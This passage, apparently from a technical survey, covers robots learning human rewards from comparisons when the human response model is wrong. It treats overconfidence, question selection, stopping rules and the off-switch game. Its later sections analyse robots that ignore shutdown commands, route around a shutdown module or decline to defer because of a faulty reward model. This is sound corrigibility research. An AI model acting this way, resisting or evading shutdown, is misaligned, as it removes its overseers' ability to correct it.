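In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The resulting belief was wider than the correct one and still led to a loss of 0.67, so a wrong model can cause losses without making the robot overconfident.

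Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the options are on the screen. It can still occur if someone watches only two of four clips before answering.

### How quickly the error grows

All these studies introduce fairly large errors. No model of people will ever be exact, so it also matters whether a very small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues studied this question for rewards learned from demonstrations, using the single best-fitting reward instead of a belief.

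The first theorem shows that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards. Each recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take, so unusual data doesn't explain the error.

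The construction changes the person's behaviour only around the recorded actions. In their example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and people with one extreme reward are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny window around the recorded one than the model predicts. If the model gives that window a probability of 10⁻¹², the real probability is about one in a thousand. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person and the model, the measure of mismatch from the previous section, is then only about 0.02. But a robot that sees an action in the window misses overwhelming evidence for the extreme reward. Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely to arise in practice because the person acts outside the window 99.9% of the time.

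Their second theorem averages over the demonstrations a person might give:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average mismatch between the person and the model at the true reward. The theorem requires the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward, to curve by at least c everywhere, for both the model and the real person. This condition is called strong log-concavity. Halving D then halves the limit on the squared error.

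We can apply the formula to the person who guesses on 10% of questions. In the clearance questions with a difference of 4, their true weight was 1 and the robot learned 0.66, a squared error of 0.11. The mismatch D at the true weight is 0.039. If the weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the softmax model has c = 0.28, so the formula limits the squared error to 0.28, well above the actual 0.11. Strictly, though, the theorem doesn't cover this person. Their guessing keeps the probability of either answer above 5%, which flattens the log-likelihood and violates the condition on c. With several weights, no single comparison meets the condition, because an answer gives no information about features on which the two options are equal. The condition would have to hold for the average over varied questions.

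A linear limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for people who misjudge the effects of their actions. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the assumed transition probabilities gives a limit of 1,000. For comparison, the guessing above gave a mismatch of 0.039.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In three grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft, simulated people misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, a small mismatch went with a small error in the reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the mismatch increased.

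They then collected landings from ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the program also stood in for the ten people, so the experiment tested only one average player, and the robot's model improved by being blended with the same program it was meant to model. Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. With several weights, an error in the robot's model of the person can also distort the trade-offs between them, as it did for speed and clearance.

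### Why other theorems are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise this work and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by 100 can produce a large distance without changing which behaviour is best, while two tiny rewards can be close together even though the best behaviour under one is the opposite of the best under the other. Their own distance depends on how the two rewards rank all possible policies. It is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are nearly unrelated.

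They assume that the robot sees the person's whole policy, as if it had unlimited demonstrations. They call a model robust only if the error stays below a given limit for every possible reward. If that limit is below 1, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the softmax, is robust to small changes in behaviour.

A similar problem is easy to construct with comparisons. Suppose one person has a weight of 0.01 on speed and another has −0.01, and neither cares about anything else. With β = 1, if one option has 2 more units of speed, the first person picks it 50.5% of the time and the second picks it 49.5% of the time. A habit of clicking the left button slightly more often could make the robot infer the opposite of either person's preference.

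How serious the mistake is depends on why the weights are small. If these people hardly care about speed, they lose almost nothing from the mistake, even though the distance between the two rewards is still 1. If they care a lot but answer very erratically, the mistake is serious. Fixing the length of w at 1 rules out such tiny weights, but the model can't then describe people who answer this erratically.

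Skalse and Abate also prove that, under the usual models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. The proof relies on rewards with huge bonuses that cancel exactly under one discount factor. For instance, the robot could receive a million points for entering a room and lose them on leaving. If the discount factor is off by 0.001, about 1,000 points no longer cancel and can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for errors about how actions change the world.

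A reward with weights only on speed and clearance can't express such bonuses, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. These results also matter less for the softmax model of comparisons, which involves no planning, than for a regret-based model.

How much harm a wrong β does depends on the amount of data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed theoretically that a wrong β does no harm given unlimited data and no restriction on the size of the reward, because it only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ghosal and colleagues later found in experiments that overestimating β was harmful. When there are only five answers, β determines how much a single mistaken answer can shift the belief.

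The worst-case theorems show that a small error in the response model can cause a large error in the inferred reward unless we also restrict the rewards, the people or the data. They don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate sketch a version that would address this by requiring robustness only over a set of likely rewards. The experiments suggest that a few natural biases often cause moderate errors, but they cover only small problems and simulated people whose behavior the researchers designed.

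The milder result is probably the better guide for a robot with a few well-chosen features and varied questions. Such a robot could still become overconfident, because the result bounds the error in the robot's estimate but not its confidence in that estimate.

### Evidence from comparisons by real people

Recent theory has begun to cover comparisons directly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a misspecified Bradley-Terry model also settles on the closest fit to people's real choice probabilities. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a robot that computes features wrongly because its model of a partly observed world is inaccurate. The paper's upper bound on the reward error has one term for this inaccuracy and another for the limited number of answers, so collecting more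 answers reduces only the second.

There seem to be very few tests of whether beliefs learned from real people's comparisons are calibrated, and the closest recent work mostly measures something else. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that were right.

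*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports this score for five Bayesian methods on a simulated walking task, where its Kalman filter had the lowest error. But the simulated people again followed the softmax model, so the test can't reveal a wrong response model.

Two other papers measure the calibration of reward models for language models. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, calibration error on a standard set of response pairs fell from 26.7% for the baseline to 5.2% for the best version. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8% on a different set, after using half the data to adjust the model's confidence. Both papers test judgments about which of two responses is better by a shared standard, not beliefs about one person's values.

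Predictions of one person's answers can be perfectly calibrated even when the weights behind them are wrong, as in the example with guessing.

Studies with real participants have tended to evaluate the learned reward itself. In *CRED*, people answered six questions per task, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the learned rewards and how demanding people found the questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* comes closer to testing a wrong response model. It compares how well rewards perform when they are learned with two different response models from the same answers, which people gave under several kinds of training and question wording.

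Ghosal and colleagues' design could directly test calibration, because they assigned the rewards and so knew the true weights. Seven people with five rewards each give 35 beliefs for each kind of feedback. If the beliefs were calibrated, about 31 or 32 of the 90% intervals for any one weight should contain its true value. Even if the results were independent, chance would often move that count by two in either direction, so a study would need many more people to detect moderate overconfidence.

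## When to ask, when to stop asking and when to defer

The robot can use the same samples that guide its actions to decide which question to ask next, whether another question is worth the person's time, and whether to let the person veto a plan. All three decisions depend on how uncertain the robot is, so a belief that is too narrow can distort them even when its mean is right.

### Volume removal

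Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by volume removal. The robot multiplies its belief by the likelihood of an answer but skips the division that makes the result add up to 1 again. The total shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. What remains after answer q is the average of P(q | Q, w) over the samples, which is the probability the robot gave to that answer. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected loss is therefore 1 minus the sum of the squares of those probabilities. With M samples, the robot looks for the question that minimises

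Σ_q [P(q | Q, w⁽¹⁾) + … + P(q | Q, w⁽ᴹ⁾)]²

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options is a best solution to this problem. The predicted probabilities of a question's K options add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and to exactly 1/K only when the probabilities are all equal. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K of the belief on average. If the K trajectories are identical, the softmax gives each one a probability of 1/K under every w, so the question reaches this limit. But the likelihood is then the same for every w, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged.

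In the two-room question, the likelihoods of A and of B each add up to 2.5 over the five arrows, so the score is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. A choice between two identical dashes also scores 12.5, so volume removal can't distinguish a useful question from a worthless one.

Volume removal has still worked in practice, because the search for a question usually gets stuck before it reaches a pair of identical options, and the questions it finds instead can be informative. Letting the person answer "about equal" also helps, because an identical pair then no longer maximizes the objective.

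### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question whose answer should tell the robot the most about w. The expected information gain, in bits, is approximately

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) × log₂[ M × P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ]

where w and w′ run over the samples. The fraction compares how likely an answer is under one sample with its average likelihood under all of them. If the options are identical, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the question is worth 0 bits. Information gain can't be negative, so this is the worst possible score.

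The same quantity is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the robot knew w. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the robot can't predict the answer. Before the two-room question, the robot gives each answer a probability of one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. At β = 1, knowing which of the five possible people was answering would still leave an average of 0.74 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.26 bits of information about w.

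A robot that assumes β = 5 expects people to answer this question almost perfectly, so it expects to gain 0.78 bits from asking. If the person's real β is 1, the answer will instead make the robot's belief less accurate on average. It lowers the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the true arrow by an average of 0.68, because a single mistaken answer sharply reduces that probability. A robot that correctly assumed β = 1 would see an average increase of 0.26 from the same question.

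The wrong β also changes how questions compare. At the correct β = 1, the one-room question is worth 0.08 bits, about a third as much as the two-room question. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 5 values them at 0.64 and 0.78 bits. If it subtracted 0.15 bits from the two-room question's value because longer clips take more of the person's patience, it would ask the one-room question, although the two-room question would still be the better choice.

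The robot looks only one question ahead, since finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues stated that this greedy method was guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. Their later journal article drops the guarantee, explaining that information gain is not adaptively submodular, which means that earlier answers can sometimes make a question more valuable.

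### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They used 100 samples of the weights and picked each question from 500,000 random ones. For each task they simulated 100 people with random weights.

Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four tasks. Its questions led to 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Its advantage was largest early on, when an error is most likely to send later questions in the wrong direction. Choosing questions at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Much of the gap in wrong answers therefore reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were.

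A study with real people is a better test, because the simulated people followed the robot's own response model. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, but the difference was significant only in the two simulations.

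These results suggest that the softmax model can identify easy questions, but not that it gets the person's error rate right. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so other people might be less consistent. Bıyık and colleagues say that the method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

### When to stop

Questions take time and patience. In a study with a real robot arm, several people complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give every question a cost, c(Q), and choose the question with the highest information gain minus cost. The robot stops asking when this difference is negative for every question.

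The proof that this is the right time to stop relies on the overlap between answers, which means a series of answers can't reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal now. So if no single question would reveal enough now to justify asking it, no series of questions would either.

This works for a series of questions that the robot fixes in advance, but not always for one that it adapts to the answers. Suppose a person cares about only one feature, speed or clearance, and wants either more or less of it, with all four possibilities equally likely. A person who doesn't care about speed answers a question about it at random, so the question gains only half a bit on average. It gains a full bit once the robot knows that speed is what matters. If asking which feature matters costs 1.1 bits and asking about one feature costs 0.6, neither question is worth asking alone. But asking which feature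 matters and then asking about that feature gains 2 bits at a total cost of 1.7. The rule can therefore stop too soon even with a perfect response model, though it is still a sensible default.

The designer also has to set a cost, in bits, for the person's time. In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned this cost so that the robot would stop asking at about the point where its alignment score levelled off. On 100 new simulated people, the rule then came close to the best possible total of information minus cost. A designer can't tune the cost this way for a real person, because calculating the alignment score requires knowing the person's true weights.

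Overconfidence makes the robot stop asking too early. In the earlier example, the person prefers either the dash or the detour and gives the right answer 60% of the time, but the robot assumes 90%. Suppose the robot asks another question only if it expects to gain more than 0.01 bits of information from the answer.

| | Robot assumes 90% | Robot assumes 60% (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first question | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
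| Stops when one answer leads by | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of questions | 8 | 25 |
| Belief when it stops | 99.9% | 91.9% |
| How often it is wrong | 23% | 8% |

The overconfident robot overvalues the questions at first and undervalues them later. At the higher cost of 0.1 bits, it would still ask a few questions, although none would be worth the person's time. At the lower cost, it stops while more answers would still help, so it gets no further answers that could change its beliefs.

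### Why the questions may not expose the error

Information gain measures how much the samples' predictions of the person's next answer differ. If the samples all share an error, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and information gain then gives the robot no reason to check it.

This happens with the person who guesses on 10% of questions, once the belief has narrowed around the wrong weights. Enough questions about trading clearance against speed would reveal the error, because the person picks clearance more often than the 85% those weights predict. But nearly all the samples give about 85%, so the robot assigns almost no value to the question.

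Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model does damage both when the machine chooses its data and when it learns from them. They split the squared error of the final predictions into three parts. The first is the error of the best prediction the model could make, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the distance between that best prediction and what the machine learned. The third depends on whether these two errors point the same way and add up, or point in opposite ways and partly cancel. Information gain has no term for this third part, or for whether the questions resemble the situations in which the machine will have to make predictions.

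In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) asked simulated people whether they would accept gambles that could win or lose them money. The learner assumed that people weigh each outcome by its probability, as in expected utility theory. When this was true, 100 questions chosen for information gain led to the same accuracy as 100 random ones, but accuracy improved faster with the chosen questions. When the people instead followed prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities and a special dislike of losses, the chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones. This bias shrank when the learner assumed that people's choices were noisier than they were.

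Random questions aren't always safer. They had an advantage in these simulations because they came from the same set of gambles used to test the predictions. For example, a robot that asks random questions about an empty room may learn little about how to behave in a crowded one.

### The off-switch game

Once the robot stops asking and has a plan, it can carry out the plan, drop it, or show it to the person and let them decide. If the robot couldn't learn anything more, it would lose nothing by acting on the mean of its belief, but a veto would give it new evidence about what the person wants.

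Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice. The plan has a value U to the person, which the robot doesn't know exactly. Acting is worth U and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0. The gain from waiting is

E[U × P(person approves | U)] − max(E[U], 0)

A fully informed person who never errs approves exactly the plans with positive value, so this gain can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

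Suppose a plan is worth +1 if the robot's favoured hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false, and the robot believes the hypothesis with probability p. If p is more than one half, acting immediately is worth 2p − 1 on average. Waiting for the person to review the plan is worth p, because the person stops it when it is bad, so waiting gains 1 − p. After the 6-to-4 split described earlier, the correct belief was 69.2%, which gives a gain of 0.31. The overconfident robot's belief was 98.8%, so it would calculate a gain of only 0.012.

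If asking is free, the robot with the correct belief and the overconfident one do the same thing. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot with the correct belief still asks, but the overconfident one acts alone and gets an average of 0.38, compared with 0.64 for asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the off-switch game's main results require free feedback.

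Deference also depends on how much the robot trusts the person. If the person makes the right decision about the plan with probability r, the gain from waiting is r − p. The robot therefore defers only if it thinks the person is right more often than the robot is. The robot with the correct belief would defer to a person who is right 80% of the time, but the overconfident one would defer only if the person were right more than 98.8% of the time. Not deferring is sometimes reasonable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

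For a robot with a Gaussian belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the gain as

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the person's chance of approving the plan rises as the plan gets better. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch were pressed by chance. A narrow belief shrinks the first term, so the robot has less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

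In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. A robot that is too uncertain asks about everything and can't pick good plans to propose, so making it as unsure as possible would make it less useful. The loss in usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When even a calibrated robot doesn't defer

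*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. Under the assistant's beliefs, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the reply. With these numbers, a 1.3% chance of confusing yes and no is enough to make booking at once better.

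Neth also doubts that an AI system will always value learning. A system may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. The second case matters for robots that store their beliefs as samples, because their updates only approximate the rule.

The person may also lack information. In an example by Garber and colleagues, only the person knows which version of an operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version some file-deleting code was written for. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. The assistant skips the question about old code because a wrong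 guess there does little harm and the person's approval is then more informative about the risky case, even though both are rational and neither is overconfident.

### When the robot's model of the reward is wrong

The off-switch game gives the robot a reason to defer only if its belief leaves room for the possibility that the plan is bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen otherwise. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.)

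In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if an unknown parameter θ is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and both values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says. The 5% of cases with both the error and θ = 1 lower the average result by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

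A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot treats it only as evidence about θ. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better for either value of θ, so it must interpret the command as a mistake. More commands can't correct it, because it assigns the true reward function zero probability.

Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the command works, the faulty version takes that route and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a robot without the error would then shut down for no reason. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that the robot has no incentive to remove.

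The LessWrong post *cirl corrigibility is fragile* accepts that a wrong model is a problem but replies that any method can fail if people implement it badly. Carey's module can fail this way too, but it has far fewer parts to get right than deference based on uncertainty, which needs a sound prior, reward function and response model. An error in any of these can also be the reason the person wants to stop the robot. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise notes that the off-switch result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational. It mentions a proposal by Thornley that wouldn't need uncertainty, in which the agent has no preference between shorter and longer trajectories.

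### Obedience

A robot that always obeyed would avoid some of these problems but would also carry out every mistaken order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare such a robot with one that treats orders as evidence about w and then does what it thinks is best. They prove that if the robot's model is right, acting on the posterior mean is at least as good on average as obeying. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, acting on the posterior mean is better, but only because the robot sometimes disobeys.

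The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features did less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed.

A wrong β changes what a robot does if it follows the posterior mean, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior. It doesn't affect a robot that follows the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain the orders without any prior, as long as their length is unrestricted, because changing β then only rescales the estimate. This robot also obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the simpler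 estimate, even though the posterior mean is optimal when the model is right. But the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't include a measure of uncertainty, so the robot can't use it to decide when to ask.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a way for a robot to test whether it is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the paper's simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. If it would often have disobeyed, its features probably can't explain what the person wants, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

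Carey replies that the test can miss other errors. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect and it passes the test. It then acts on its own and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

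## Ways to keep the belief from becoming too sure

The robot assumed 90% accuracy for a person who managed only 60% because the designer had fixed the noise level before the first question. The robot can instead infer the person's accuracy from the same answers, along with the reward parameters.

### Learning how reliable the person is

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the dash and the detour, and considers every accuracy between 50% and 100% equally likely. Each hypothesis now combines a preference with an accuracy, such as "prefers the detour and answers correctly 70% of the time". A 6-to-4 split in the person's answers favours the majority option, but it also makes high accuracies unlikely. The table shows the robot's belief in the majority option.

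| Split in ten answers | Robot assumes 90% | Robot learns the accuracy | Robot knows it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 98.8% | 72.6% | 69.2% |
| 7 to 3 | 99.98% | 88.7% | 83.5% |
| 8 to 2 | 99.9998% | 96.7% | 91.9% |

The robot that learns the accuracy is still a little too sure about this person, because the average accuracy under its prior is 75%. With so few answers, the prior matters a lot. If the prior excluded accuracies below 80%, a 6-to-4 split would still give the majority option a probability of at least 94%.

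In the softmax model, the robot can learn β in the same way, with each sample containing values for both β and w. The designer then has to fix the length of w, because the answers identify only the product βw.

The robot can add the threshold δ for "about equal" answers to its belief in the same way, but the extra unknowns make it harder to choose questions. Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. The robot can pick the question that reveals the most about w alone, but it needs a separate set of w samples for every sampled value of β and δ, so 100 samples become 10,000. Or it can pick the question that reveals the most about all the unknowns together. This takes far less computation, but some questions will mostly reveal how the person answers instead of what they want.

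*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) gives the unknown noise variance its own prior and derives a stopping rule from the joint belief. The system stops asking questions once the posterior gives a high enough probability that its chosen option falls short of the best one by no more than a set fraction. The rule remains valid even when the system chooses questions based on earlier answers, but a wrong response model can invalidate it because the guarantee depends on the posterior.

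Modelling an unreliable person correctly doesn't make their answers more informative. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent made the best choice only 60% of the time, and the algorithm needed about 100 rounds to preliminarily identify the agent's attitude to risk.

### Allowing for random answers

No value of β describes the person who guesses on 10% of questions, but one more parameter does. Let ε be the share of questions on which the person picks at random. With two options,

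P(A | Q, w) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β w·ΔΦ)) + ε/2

With ε = 0.1, the model can match this person's behavior exactly, so more answers lead to a clearance weight of 1 instead of 0.66. The extra term also limits how much a single mistake can change the belief. With β = 5, one accidental choice of the dash multiplied the odds between two of the arrows by about 22,000, but with ε = 0.1 it can multiply them by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19.

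The robot can learn ε only from questions of varied difficulty. In the clearance questions with a difference of 4, a weight of 1 with 10% guessing and a weight of 0.66 with no guessing both predict 6.6% errors. In easier questions, with a difference of 8, they predict 5.0% and 0.5%. A robot that seeks information only about w has little reason to ask these easier questions, so the designer may have to schedule a few. The likelihood is no longer log-concave, so the belief can have several peaks, and the sampler should start from several places.

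*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) makes the noise depend on the question in another way. In its model, the person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it, with errors that grow with an option's squared distance from that point. Even if one option is ideal, the predicted chance of choosing it is below 100%, which has an effect similar to ε. How far below depends on a noise constant, and a wrong constant would again give the belief the wrong width.

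Work in operations research often avoids a probability model of errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that keeps its questions informative even if a limited number of past answers are inconsistent. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) allows a set share of the answers to be wrong. But it also gives an example in which the person's true preference falls outside the set that the system considers, because the person follows a version of prospect theory while the system assumes a simpler theory such as expected utility.

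### Several people with different reliability

Members of a family that shares a robot might want the same things from it, but some may answer more carefully than others. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and another 60%. The first picks the detour once, and the second picks the dash twice. If the robot uses each person's own accuracy, the odds are 19/1.5² = 8.4 to 1 in favour of the detour. If it uses their average accuracy of 77.5% for both, the odds are 3.4 to 1 in favour of the dash.

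*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each person their own β and lets the robot choose whom to ask. For each person, the robot calculates how accurate its belief should be after their answer, averaged over the possible weights and answers. It then asks the person whose answer should make its belief most accurate.

A less reliable person is sometimes better to ask, because how often they err can reveal the size of a weight. If two options differ by 1 in clearance, a person with β = 1 picks the one with more clearance 62% of the time if the weight on clearance is 0.5 and 73% of the time if it is 1. A person who never errs picks it every time with either weight.

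Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations with three features and 21 people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, choosing whom to ask gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most reliable person, asking someone at random, or always asking a person with β = 1. The robot started with reliable people, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, and later moved to less reliable ones.

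The main weakness of this test is that the robot knew every β in advance. If it overestimated an unreliable person's β, it would give their mistakes too much weight. The robot could instead learn the β values jointly with w. If everyone shares the same w, the answers identify the ratios between their β values even when the length of w isn't fixed. But if family members want different things, a robot that fits a single w with several values of β will treat some of their disagreement as error.

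### Learning biases from data

Reliability alone can't describe a person who errs in a consistent direction. Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming a particular bias. They trained a neural network to predict behaviour from a reward and a map, then worked backwards through it from observed behaviour to infer the reward.

Any behaviour fits some combination of reward and bias, so inferring both requires further assumptions. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One first trains a planning network on tasks with known rewards. The other is given no rewards, so it starts with a network trained to plan well and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

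The tests used 8,000 simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds. The demonstrators were perfect, short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways, with and without random noise. On average, planning with the learned rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum when some rewards were known and 86.4% when none were. Planning with rewards inferred by assuming that demonstrators were noisily rational earned 79.7%, and assuming that they were perfect reduced this to 67.0%. Without the initial training on good planning, the second method earned only 2.6%.

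The network introduced errors. For perfect demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned ones. The exact planner also earned at least 96% for four of the five biases without noise, although it didn't model them, but less than 10% for some of the noisy demonstrators. The network's errors therefore lowered the results more than most of the biases did, and ignoring noise lowered them far more than either.

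A household robot won't get 8,000 demonstrations from one person. It could ask a few practice questions with an assigned reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β, and use the answers to choose between two or three known biases. But people may apply an assigned reward more consistently than their own values. Shah and colleagues' methods also return a single reward for each task, so a robot using those methods would still need another way to represent its uncertainty.

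### Checking the model against the answers

A robot can also test its response model before relying on it. If the person picks the better option 90% of the time, the chance that they pick it six or fewer times in ten is 1.3%. A 6-to-4 split is therefore a good reason to doubt the 90% figure, whichever option is better.

With ten answers, the check misses many errors. A person who is right 60% of the time produces a split of 6 to 4 or closer in only 56% of sessions. With twenty answers, a majority of 14 or fewer is about as unlikely under the 90% model as that split is with ten, and the same person produces one in 87% of sessions. These figures assume a single check, so a robot that repeats it after every answer will raise more false alarms.

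The check for the person who guesses on 10% of questions has to use a different kind of question from those the robot has already asked. Suppose the robot asks 40 questions with a clearance difference of 8. Under the fitted model, the probability of two or more errors is less than 2%, but this person makes that many about 60% of the time. Answering 40 such questions would be tedious for one person, though a designer could spread them over many users.

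Errors that affect all of a person's answers need a different check. Someone who misreads the buttons still gives consistent answers, so the model seems to fit very well. One question with an obvious answer, such as whether the robot should knock over a child, would expose this mistake.

### Low reliability as a sign of a missing feature

If the best-fitting β is low, the person may be careless, or they may care about something the robot doesn't measure. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) treats a low β as a warning of the second problem. The robot holds a joint belief over w and β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every direction of w, the robot flags the problem and can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. Averaging over β has a similar effect without a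 threshold. When no candidate w fits an input, a β near 0 becomes more probable, and the belief about w stays close to the prior.

In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, the belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

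The method failed in another arrangement of the same task, where some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from these paths that the laptop mattered. The opposite mistake is also possible. Most people lowered the cup gradually when they wanted it near the table, but the robot's feature rewarded pushing it down immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together led to the right weights.

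Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people physically correct the arm while it moved. To estimate β quickly, the robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. For example, a push to straighten a tilted cup is a very inefficient way to change the cup's height. Estimating β led to behaviour closer to what people wanted than a fixed β did when they corrected something outside the robot's features (p = 0.001). The difference was not significant when they corrected a known feature.

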